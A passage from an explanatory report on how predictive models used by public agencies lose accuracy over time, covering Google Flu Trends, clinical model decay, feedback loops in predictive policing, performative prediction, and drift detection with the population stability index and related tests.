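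The updated model later made the opposite mistake, overestimating flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. In the week of 13 January 2013, it put flu at 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* (which wrongly calls these shares of the population). Its estimated peak for the 2012–13 season also came three weeks late. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013.

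Google's explanation, given in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), was that the model was susceptible to heightened media coverage. If reports of a severe season lead healthy people to search for flu symptoms, the same number of searches will correspond to fewer sick people, which is concept shift.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) attributes at least part of the problem to changes in Google's search service. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would see possible diagnoses. Either change could increase flu-related searches even if no more people had flu.

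The second explanation fits the timing better, because one winter's news can't explain overestimates that began in 2011. But the evidence for it is indirect. Google never published the full list of search terms in the model, so outsiders could not check which had become more common. Both causes may have contributed, and media coverage could well explain why the error grew much larger in early 2013.

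*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the model's reputation as a failure is "probably misplaced", because the most widely cited criticism followed an anomalous season. This is a reasonable defence of the size of the error in January 2013, when the model overestimated by six percentage points, almost six times its previous largest overestimate, according to InformationWeek. The defence is weaker for the two-year run of overestimates, since most of those weeks fell outside that season.

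The developers, Copeland and colleagues, say they judged accuracy mainly by when the season started and peaked, and only secondarily by the number of cases. By that standard, a peak three weeks late was arguably a more serious failure than the error in the curve's height.

Over the same period, Flu Trends had an average error about 56% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's older figures. But a model that combined the searches with the CDC's figures had an average error about 25% smaller than the projection's, so the searches still contained useful information, as New York's reports did when Balachandar and colleagues combined them with inspection ratings. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who also wrote the evaluation that blamed Google's search changes, say in *Twitter* (2014) that the flaws of Flu Trends are not inherent to the whole field.

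Google recalibrated its Flu Trends model again for the 2013–14 season, but an evaluation found that it still had problems. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 without giving a reason.

### Models followed for several years

The medical models below all learn from hospital records rather than reports from the public. Staff create these records for every patient, so who appears in the data depends much less on who chooses to make a report. These models might therefore lose accuracy more slowly than a complaint-based score, but no study has compared the two.

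*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several long follow-up studies. One used 1.83 million Maryland hospital discharge records from 2016–2018 to test four models that predicted which emergency patients would die in hospital. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and declined gradually in performance over the two and a half years of the study. Another study tested five heart surgery risk models on UK data from 2012–2019 and found strong evidence of decline, as both the patients and the importance of different risk factors changed.

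A third study followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the beginning, but their calibration got worse because the condition's frequency and its relationship to the recorded features both changed. A hospital that gave preventive treatment to everyone above a fixed risk would therefore have treated too many or too few patients.

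An earlier paper by Vela and others, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), is one of two that Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, cite for the claim that most clinical models become substantially less effective within years. Xiong and colleagues' own results allow a more exact estimate. They studied models that predict suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They trained models on data up to each year from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on later years. They measured the effect of age as

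(AUC of a new model − AUC of the old model) ÷ (AUC of the new model − 0.5)

The loss is the share of the new model's advantage over random ranking that the old model lacks. Random ranking has an AUC of 0.50, so if a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an old one has 0.77, the loss is 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or 10%.

An ordinary logistic regression trained on all the data available at the time lost an average of 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. If a new model had an AUC of 0.80, those losses would reduce it to about 0.785 and 0.764, so even the eight-year-old model would still be of some use. Models trained on a single year of data declined faster and lost more than 17% in eight years, perhaps because they had fitted more of that year's peculiarities. A method that Xiong and colleagues designed to slow this decline lost 7.7% over the same period.

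Models can also lose accuracy at different speeds in different places. At Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, the single-year models were 11.5% less accurate after two years than a model trained on newer data from Massachusetts.

Research on text is closer to the case of complaints and consultation responses. *Drift Happens* includes a test of models that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, which members of the public wrote by choice between 2014 and 2023. For recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, the average squared error was up to 0.128 (roughly 18%) higher on later reviews than on reviews from the training period, reaching about 0.82. For networks trained only on the earliest reviews, the error rose by almost twice as much, 0.242 on average.

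The model whose error rose least in that test, by 0.043, was built on DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model whose weights the researchers left unchanged. All the models of this kind started with errors of at least 0.806, so its average error on later reviews must have been at least 0.849, higher than the recurrent networks' 0.82. An agency that chose a model because its accuracy declined slowly could therefore get one that was less accurate for most of the time it was in use. On reviews from far enough in the future, however, the models that had fitted the old reviews most closely were among the least accurate.

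A score that predicts what an inspector will find can go wrong in more ways than one that predicts a star rating or the stance of a consultation response, because those both reflect opinions expressed in the text.

In the same study, models that sorted scientific papers by subject decayed much less. Most lost only about 3 points of AUC on later papers, from around 97% or 98%, in data spanning 25 years. News seems to change faster. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a language model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later months, the first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 30% higher.

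### Gradual, sudden, seasonal or no decay

Accuracy declines gradually when small changes such as new patients, new treatments or new words in the news add up. Slow changes in who lives in a neighbourhood could affect public reports in the same way. The decline is hard to notice because each month's drop is smaller than the ordinary variation in the results.

A new rule or form can make a model less accurate in a day. Around 2016, American hospitals were changing to a new system of diagnosis codes. When Xiong and colleagues tested models on patients from 2020, one standard method had an AUC of 0.850 if trained on data up to 2016, but 0.833 if trained on data up to 2015. Chicago's new food code was a more extreme case, since it abolished the outcome that the model predicted. For a score based on complaints, the number of new apps, forms and laws since training may therefore be a better guide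 to its accuracy than the number of years.

A sudden change can also come from a supplier. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and answered 25.5% of the questions differently the second time. Some of this may have been the normal randomness of language models. But a department that sorts consultation responses with a model hosted by another company could see its results change when neither the public nor the department has done anything differently.

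Seasonal changes reverse by themselves. Washington receives more rodent requests in some seasons than in others, although studies in other cities suggest that rat populations don't vary much over the year. The share of requests that lead inspectors to burrows is also fairly steady. A model that predicts the number of requests therefore needs to account for the season, but one that predicts whether inspectors will find burrows may hardly need to. In Chicago, the violations themselves were seasonal. If an agency there had tested its model in July and again in January, it could have mistaken a seasonal difference in accuracy for a permanent loss.

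Some models show no loss, at least for a while. Washington's model was as accurate on new requests as in its earlier tests, and the kidney injury models kept their ranking ability for nine years. This can happen when the features describe things that change slowly, such as the age of a building.

These patterns make a single yearly rate misleading, even for one model. The logistic regression for suicide risk lost 5.1% of its advantage in two years. At that pace it would have lost about 20% in eight years, but the average loss over eight years was 12.1%. On patients from 2020, the version trained on data up to 2015 had an AUC of 0.824, and the one trained on data up to 2019 had 0.888. The older version's advantage was therefore more than 16% smaller after only four more years, a larger drop than the eight-year average. An agency that scheduled retraining by the average loss would have retrained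 too late in this case.

The measured rate of decline also depends on what the old model is compared with. When Xiong and colleagues tested new versions of this regression on patients from the same year as the training data, the average AUC was 0.800. The version trained up to 2015 scored higher than that on patients from 2020, apparently because those patients were easier to rank. A hospital that compared the old model only with the model's own past results would have seen no decline, although a newer model would have ranked the same patients much more accurately.

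## What happens when the score affects which cases are reported and checked?

Suppose a housing office receives 1,000 complaints, inspects the 100 with the highest scores, and finds violations in 60 of them. The office knows that 60% of its inspections found violations, but it can't tell from its records how many of the other 900 complaints were about real violations. If 5% were, the model caught 60 of 105 violations, or 57%. If 20% were, it caught 60 of 240, or 25%.

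An agency knows outcomes only for the cases that someone decided to check, which is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process that people want to improve. Retraining may not help, because if the model wrongly gives low scores to some kind of complaint, nobody inspects those complaints and the next training set contains no evidence of the mistake.

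### Two districts with the same risk

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and 1,000 new street hazards appear in each every month. Residents report 40 of them in North and 20 in South. Inspectors make 60 visits a month, and half the visits in each district find an unreported hazard. A model scores each district by its share of the recorded hazards, and the city retrains it monthly.

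The file starts with one month of reports, so North's score is 67%, although the correct figure is 50%. The next two rounds depend on where the inspectors go and what the city adds to the file. Each cell shows the hazards on file for North and South, with North's score in brackets:

| Added to the file | Where inspectors go | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Anywhere | 80 and 40 (67%) | 120 and 60 (67%) |
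| Reports and inspectors' finds | Both districts, in proportion to score | 100 and 50 (67%) | 160 and 80 (67%) |
| Reports and inspectors' finds | Only the district with the higher score | 110 and 40 (73%) | 180 and 60 (75%) |
| Inspectors' finds only | Only the district with the higher score | 70 and 20 (78%) | 100 and 20 (83%) |

The gap stays fixed if the city trains the model only on reports, because inspections then have no effect on the data. It also stays fixed if inspectors divide their visits in proportion to the scores. They then find twice as many hazards in North because they go there twice as often, and that result seems to confirm the model.

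The gap grows if all the inspectors go to the higher-scoring district and the city adds what they find. North's score levels off at 78% if reports still come in from South, but keeps rising towards 100% without them. None of the four policies brings the score closer to 50%.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a similar loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their simplest model, a police officer visits one of two districts each day, with probabilities proportional to each district's recorded crimes, and only crimes that the officer discovers are added to the records. If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the starting counts. With starting counts of 40 and 20, the first district would end up with 61% to 73% of the visits about two times in three. If the officer finds a crime on 10%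 of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, they eventually go only to the second.

Reports from residents weaken this effect. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, the area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model used only crimes that police discovered, that area ended up with every patrol. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60%. But they assume that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. In the two-district city, where this isn't true, reports would pull the model towards 67% instead of the true share.

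Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction in which the police discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in a district if it gets 90% of the patrols. This cancels the effect of patrolling the district so often. The correction doesn't address unequal reporting, and they warn that their solutions might not work if reports don't follow true crime rates.

### The Bogotá simulation

Companies that sell software that predicts where crime will occur have responded to concerns about feedback by saying they use victims' reports, not arrests. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether a model based on victims' reports could still send police to the wrong places.

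The study used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 randomly chosen people in 19 districts of Bogotá, Colombia, by the city's chamber of commerce. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

The team simulated six years of crime to match these rates, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, they used the models to select the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. The team repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

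The model trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reports gave Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, only 20.4% of its true number. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, got 126.1% of its true number. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the problem isn't specific to one kind of model.

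Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but often picked the wrong squares, because one rate per district doesn't show where in the district crimes went unreported. Akpinar and colleagues say a full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which no survey could realistically provide. Surveys also usually record where victims live, while police need to know where the crimes happened.

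These results are strong evidence of how unequal reporting affects a ranking, partly because the model's form closely matches the process that generated the simulated crimes. A real model would probably do worse. But the study keeps reporting rates fixed and leaves out any effect of patrols on crime, so it measures a gap like the one in the first row of the table without showing whether the gap would grow. The errors also didn't simply follow poverty, since Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts.

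### Accounts from people who run the models

The best source on real cases of feedback is *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018), which is based on interviews with 27 people who worked on predictive models for public bodies in five countries outside the United States.

A modeller at a regional police force was trying to predict where human trafficking would occur, but the force had very few reports of it. Then an intelligence officer got a tip-off and looked into car washes, which the force had hardly investigated before. The new cases dominated the data, and the model began to predict trafficking only at car washes. The modeller said the force had produced "models that tell us where car washes are". Trafficking may well have been common at car washes, but the force could not tell from its data whether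 it was rarer elsewhere, because nobody had looked as hard there.

The same modeller described how one woman's calls distorted a model. She rang the police whenever her child was out after 10pm, and about half an hour later the child would turn out to be safe. The force was using past calls to plan staffing for missing-person cases, and the model learned from hers that children always go missing at 10pm. The modeller had to remove her calls by hand.

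Feedback can also make predictions less accurate within weeks. The police lead on a project to predict crime locations in a large city said that the probability of being correct "just tanked" in the first four weeks of the trial. Patrols had displaced and dispersed crime from the predicted locations. It wasn't clear whether officers had dealt with the easiest cases or criminals had changed their behaviour. The team began updating the model every two to three weeks and added data on where police had gone and what they did there. Predictions improved with the third update.

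These are individual recollections, and the interviewers took notes instead of recording the conversations. They are good evidence that such failures happen, but they can't show how common the failures are.

### How the public responds

If a low score leads the city to delay or skip a repair, the residents who reported the problem may not report problems again, and the lack of reports then keeps the score low.

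The largest relevant dataset comes from FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, graffiti and similar problems to local councils. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people made between 2007 and 2013. People whose first report led to a repair were 57% more likely to send a second. This difference affects the dataset as a whole because about 61% of the reports came from people who had already sent at least one.

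The comparison is observational, so the difference may be partly because efficient councils serve places where people are keener to report. But the difference fits the finding from Boston that people reported more after the city told them it had finished the work they requested.

Even if repairs caused the whole 57% increase in repeat reporting, the loop would be fairly slow. Suppose a city repairs 80% of first-reported problems in a high-scoring district and 40% in a low-scoring one. First-time reporters in the high-scoring district would then be about 19% more likely to report again than those in the low-scoring one. No study seems to have followed the whole loop, from a low score to slower repairs to fewer reports.

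People with an interest in the outcome may also learn which wording gets priority. If tenants notice that inspectors come sooner when a complaint mentions a baby, more complaints will mention babies, and the word will become a weaker sign of urgency. There is less evidence for this. Credit repair firms already send complaints in bulk from templates, but there is no proof that they chose the wording to influence a risk score.

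Several people whom Veale and colleagues interviewed worried that the public would game the models. A tax agency's head of analytics feared that its model would become less useful if the public knew the weights. A contractor said that people in the field worried about gangs sending nine people through an application process to learn what gets someone arrested, so that a tenth could get through. The published interviews don't describe a confirmed case of the public gaming a model.

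### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of these loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write θ for a model's weights, D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an agency uses that model, and ℓ for the model's error on a case Z. A model θ* is stable if

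θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, if the agency uses the model, collects the resulting data and retrains, it gets the same model back.

An example adapted from theirs shows how retraining reaches such a point. Without a score, inspectors would record a problem on 60% of North's streets and 40% of South's each month. With a score, they look harder where predicted risk is high, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.3 points to the recorded rate, and each point below subtracts 0.3. If the model predicts 60% for North, inspectors record problems on 63% of its streets. The retrained model then predicts 63%, and inspectors record 63.9%. With repeated retraining, the predicted and recorded rates settle at 64.3% for North and 35.7% for South.

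At that point the predictions match the city's records exactly, so the model is perfectly calibrated to them. But if the original gap came from unequal reporting, the records could look like this even with equally bad streets. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a point always fit the model. An agency can test for stability by retraining on current data and checking whether the new model is better, but this test can't show whether the predictions match the true risk.

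A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate one. In the example, a model that predicted 75% for North and 25% for South would have an average squared error of 0.225 instead of 0.230, because inspectors' reactions would make the records more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Low error is a poor goal here, since the city would achieve it by making its inspections more uneven.

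Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data, and the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Their experiment used a real dataset but simulated people's reactions to the model, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice. The police project that recovered at its third update may have been approaching a stable point, but its new data on patrols could also explain the recovery.

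### When a successful intervention looks like model failure

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 buildings a 60% risk of a broken boiler this winter and another 100 a 20% risk. If the city does nothing, 60 boilers break in the first group and 20 in the second, and the model's AUC is 0.71. If the city instead sends engineers to the first group, and only 10 boilers break there while 20 still break in the second, the AUC falls to 0.40, which is worse than random ranking.

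The model was right and the city prevented 50 breakdowns, but an evaluator who compared predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model had failed. If the city then retrained the model on that winter's data, it would rate the first group as safer, and the city might send its engineers elsewhere the following year.

An intervention can also increase reporting. The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025) summarises two studies of a programme in Buffalo, New York. City staff go door to door in a few poor blocks, listen to residents, remove rubbish and board up empty houses. The researchers used 11 years of data to compare properties in these blocks with similar ones elsewhere. In the six months after the clean-up, residents of these blocks were 42% more likely to report drug crimes to 911 and 9% more likely to request services through 311.

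The researchers conclude that people were reporting more, not that conditions had got worse. Residents in focus groups supported this, and some said the clean-up had shown them the city was worth contacting. Some doubt remains because the programme did not choose blocks at random. The researchers advise cities to consult residents and other data before drawing conclusions. A model that treated the extra calls as extra crime would raise the scores of the blocks the city had just improved.

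*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime policy in Bolivia. It tracks crimes separately from reports, which are all a real agency sees. In the simulation, trust in institutions affects the chance that a crime is reported.

### Estimating risk under a fixed decision

When help succeeds, a dangerous situation can look safe in the data used to train a model. Coston and colleagues partly solve this problem by estimating every family's risk under one fixed decision, such as not investigating a call. For that decision, they train the model only on calls that the agency did not investigate, so help that followed an investigation can't hide the risk.

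The evaluation has to cover the investigated calls too, where nobody saw what would have happened without an investigation. For these, the method uses a predicted outcome. It then corrects the average using the prediction errors on calls that the agency left alone. If T is 1 for an investigated call and 0 otherwise, π is the estimated chance of investigation, Y is the observed outcome and ŝ₀ is the predicted risk without investigation, the estimated average risk is the mean of

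ŝ₀ + (1 − T)/(1 − π) × (Y − ŝ₀)

An uninvestigated call that had a 25% chance of being left alone counts four times in the correction, because it also represents three similar calls that the agency investigated. The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning it remains reliable if either the model of outcomes or the model of decisions is right.

The team tested this on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, using another call within six months as the outcome. A standard model looked better than the new one under the usual evaluation, but the new one looked better under the doubly robust evaluation, which also showed that the standard model underestimated risk.

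The team also tested how well each model identified children whom the county later placed outside the home. The standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the new one 0.62. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, the standard model would have identified about 50% of these children and the new one 73%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although this test partly rewards agreement with the county's social workers, who influence placements.

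The method needs three assumptions:

- Investigating one family doesn't affect another family's outcome. This is plausible for child welfare, but less so for street repairs, if neighbours who see a repair start to report more.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Nobody can test this. It would fail if call workers responded to fear in a caller's voice and did not record it.
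- Every kind of case has some chance of being left alone. An agency that checks every case above a threshold breaks this rule for exactly the cases it most wants to know about.

The method also leaves the reporting problem unsolved, since a second call still depends on someone choosing to make it.

A further obstacle for scores that predict what an inspector will find is that the outcome is known only for inspected cases. Coston and colleagues could use later calls as their outcome, but not placement, because the county records later calls whether or not it investigated the first one and observes placement only after an investigation. A housing office has the same difficulty with violations unless it also inspects some buildings at random.

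## How can drift be detected when outcomes arrive late or never?

The Colorado child welfare model predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years, so nobody can fully check a score until two years after the call. Inspection results come sooner, but only for the cases that someone inspects, and an objection to a draft law never gets an outcome. Until outcomes arrive, an operator's only evidence is the inputs and the scores. Comparing new inputs and scores with old ones is quick and easy, and it can show that something has changed, but usually not whether the scores are now wrong.

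### The population stability index

Banks have the same problem, because a borrower may take a year to default. Many of them watch their credit scores with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the training cases into score bands, works out the share of cases in each band and compares it with the share among recent cases. If q is a band's share in training and p is its share now, then

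PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Suppose the low, medium and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of cases in training and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band adds −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022. The medium band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. The index is the sum, about 0.063.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary thresholds as 0.1 and 0.25. A value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, one between the two a small change, and one of 0.25 or more a substantial change. By this standard, 0.063 indicates no substantial change. But the high band has grown by half, so an agency that inspects every case in it has 50% more inspections to do.

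The marks also don't adjust for the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without considering error rates. A better yardstick is the range of values the index would take if nothing had changed. It would then approximately follow a chi-square distribution (a standard reference curve) multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of old and new cases. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, confirm this in simulations and derive similar results for two related measures.

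With three bands and 10,000 training cases, an office that received 50 new reports a month would see the index rise above roughly 0.12 by chance alone in one month in twenty. With 1,000 new reports a month, that threshold would be 0.007. An index of 0.063 could therefore easily be due to chance in the small office, but would almost certainly reflect a real change in the large one. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) likewise object that using fixed thresholds leads to replacing the model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

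The index can raise false alarms every day when daily batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches at random from a census dataset, so there was no drift, and set the alarm threshold at 0.2 with ten bands. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on almost none with 300 or more. Much of this follows from the formula, since with ten bands and 50 new cases the index averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed.

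An analyst who compares this month with last month, instead of with a much larger training file, may misapply the yardstick by leaving out the 1/n term. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* finds that omitting this term raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32% when the two samples are the same size.

An analyst who looks only at statistical significance can mistake a trivial change in a very large sample for an important one. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change significant (p = 0.15%), but it is too small for a bank to rebuild a model over. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain. In the three-band example, the overlap is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, meaning that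 nine tenths of the cases still fall in the same bands.

Even with the right yardstick, the index can miss a good deal:

- Offsetting changes. If complaints mention children more often, which raises scores, but come from newer buildings, which lowers them, the score bands may barely move. An analyst can compute an index for every feature as well, but 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.
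- Changes in meaning. If a city raises its legal minimum temperature, the same complaints get the same scores, and the index is zero although the risk has changed.
- Empty bands. If a band has no recent cases, the formula gives infinity. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases in each band, which may mean merging some.

The triage office in the earlier example would not have detected its problem with this index. The model flagged 17% of reports at the start and 12.5% after the app and the change in wording. With flagged and unflagged reports as the two bands, the index is 0.016, yet the office was missing twice as many serious hazards as before. Narrower bands might have picked up more of the change but could not have shown that it was harmful.

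### Telling old cases from new ones

The index looks at one number at a time. A two-sample test can look at whole cases, by asking whether a computer can tell which ones are new:

1. Label every training case "old" and every recent case "new", and take equal numbers of each.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict the label.
3. Test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and will be right about 50% of the time.
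4. If it does better than chance would allow, the inputs have changed. With 200 test cases, an accuracy of about 56% is enough at the 5% level.

Staff can read the cases that the classifier most confidently labels "new" to see what is different. If many of them were reports about smoking e-bike batteries, for example, staff would recognize the change without further analysis.

The test needs a lot of data, though. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) changed two sets of images in many ways and measured how often different methods detected the changes. One of the alternatives compared the original model's scores on old and new images using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

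| New cases | Changes found by the old-or-new classifier | Changes found by comparing the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% |

Comparing scores worked best overall, and it is convenient for an agency that already stores them. But it was weak at detecting one kind of change that matters for public input. When the researchers removed some of the images of one class, a change much like label shift, comparing scores detected it only 7% of the time with 100 or 200 cases and 40% of the time with 1,000.

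These percentages are for images, so they won't apply to complaints, but later work on other data had similar results. In Singh's census test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after a large shift in people's ages, and the old-or-new classifier on at most 46%. The classifier had a fixed alarm threshold, and a lower one might have detected the shift on more days. Singh's article says that a correction for multiple testing substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables give the same counts with and without the correction.

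*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) finds that a trained classifier can't do much better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests when the average of every feature moves. A classifier should do better when only the combinations of features change. For example, if reports mention smoke and bicycles each as often as before, but now mention them together, testing each feature separately won't detect the change.

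All these tests also react to harmless shifts. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits that researchers usually treat as one population. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not impair the model's performance.

One proposed way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to get the true answers for the cases that look most unusual and check the model on those. This needs far fewer answers than checking every case. But each hazard report checked still requires an inspector's visit, and the model will probably be less accurate on the most unusual reports than on reports overall.

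### Estimating how many cases are serious

If an operator is willing to assume label shift, the scores can reveal something more useful, the share of new cases that are serious. At the start, the triage model flagged 80% of serious reports and 10% of minor ones. If π is the share of reports that are serious, the overall flag rate must be

flag rate = 0.80 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π)

and therefore

π = (flag rate − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

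After the app is introduced, the model flags 270 of 2,000 reports, or 13.5%. The formula gives 0.035/0.70, or 5%, which is the correct share of serious reports, without any inspections. The office could then use the 5% in the odds correction to fix its scores.

The estimate is less precise than the flag rate, because dividing by 0.70 also enlarges the sampling error. With 2,000 reports, the 5% estimate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. With 200 reports, the margin is about 7 points, which makes the estimate hardly useful. The margin is wider still if the model is worse at separating serious from minor reports.

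The larger danger is that the formula depends on the model still flagging 80% of serious reports and 10% of minor ones. If people start wording serious reports differently and the model flags only 60% of them, the overall flag rate falls to 12.5%, and the formula puts the share of serious reports at 3.6% when it is still 5%. The office would conclude that hazards had become rarer, and the odds correction would lower scores that were already too low for many of the serious reports.

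The estimate can also be too high. Suppose AI tools make minor reports sound more urgent, so the model flags 15% of them instead of 10%, while still flagging 80% of serious ones. The overall flag rate rises to 18.25%, and the formula estimates that about 12% of reports are serious, more than double the true share, which is still 5%. Because the wording of public input is especially prone to change, an agency should treat this estimate as a reason to send inspectors, not as a substitute for them.

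### Why inputs alone can't reveal accuracy

Even a more sophisticated method can't, in general, detect the change in wording on its own, because two different situations can produce exactly the same inputs.

Suppose the office records only whether the model flagged each report, and this month it flagged 270 of 2,000. One explanation is label shift, in which the model flags serious and minor reports at the same rates as before. Another is covariate shift, in which the probability that a report is serious is the same as it was at the start, 47% for flagged reports and 2.4% for unflagged ones.

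| | If it was label shift | If it was covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged reports | 270 | 270 |
| Serious reports among them | 80 | 127 |
| Serious reports the model missed | 20 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 90.8% |

The office's records are identical in both columns, so no calculation on them can show which column is true. If concept shift is also possible, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, since the records don't rule out that every flag is wrong and every unflagged report is serious.

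Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, we can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift determines P(Y|X) for the new cases. Covariate shift assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged, which is enough provided that the new inputs are of kinds that appeared in the old data. Under label shift, P(Y|X) can be calculated using the new prevalence. A method that is right under one assumption will generally be wrong under the other.

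Such methods can still be useful, but each depends on an assumption that the operator has to judge using information outside the data. Garg and colleagues' own method estimates the error rate from the model's confidence. If the model was wrong on 11% of old cases, the method finds the confidence level that 11% of old cases fell below, say 0.70. If 15% of this month's cases fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 15%. On various image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

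Estimating error from a model's confidence works as long as the model is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence may stop tracking accuracy when the data shifts, and that different models can agree more even when they are consistently wrong. In the triage office, if serious reports begin to look like typical minor ones, the model will be confidently wrong about them, and the estimated error rate could fall while the true one rises. The paper proposes adding a broadly trained general model as a second reference. That may help with unfamiliar wording, but a general model has no information about whether a particular boiler is broken.

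When outcomes are rare, a model's confidence may be much too high for the rare class and about right for the common one. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence separately for each class, which also makes it possible to estimate the AUC and other measures besides accuracy. This is a sensible improvement for risk scores, because the rare class is usually the one that matters, but Garg and colleagues' proof still applies.

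Other methods reweight old cases until they resemble the new ones, then measure the model's error on the reweighted set. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) divides each feature and the model's prediction into ten bands. It then weights the old cases so that each band holds the same share of them as of the new cases, while changing the old data as little as possible. On tabular data, its error estimates were 30% to 70% better than those of competing methods.

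These estimates go wrong if the link has changed. In the earlier example, the error rate stayed at 5% for potholes but rose from 20% to 35% for loose cables. If each made up half of the new reports, reweighting the old cases would predict an error rate of 12.5%, but the true rate would be 20%. Amoukou and colleagues state that they assume some model does well on both old and new data. If the two are "genuinely incompatible", neither their method nor any other reweighting method can be expected to work.

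*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on these estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from. The paper tries to handle a change in population and a fault in the data at the same time. This is closer to what happens with a new reporting app, which brings in new people and a new form together.

### Watching errors as outcomes come in

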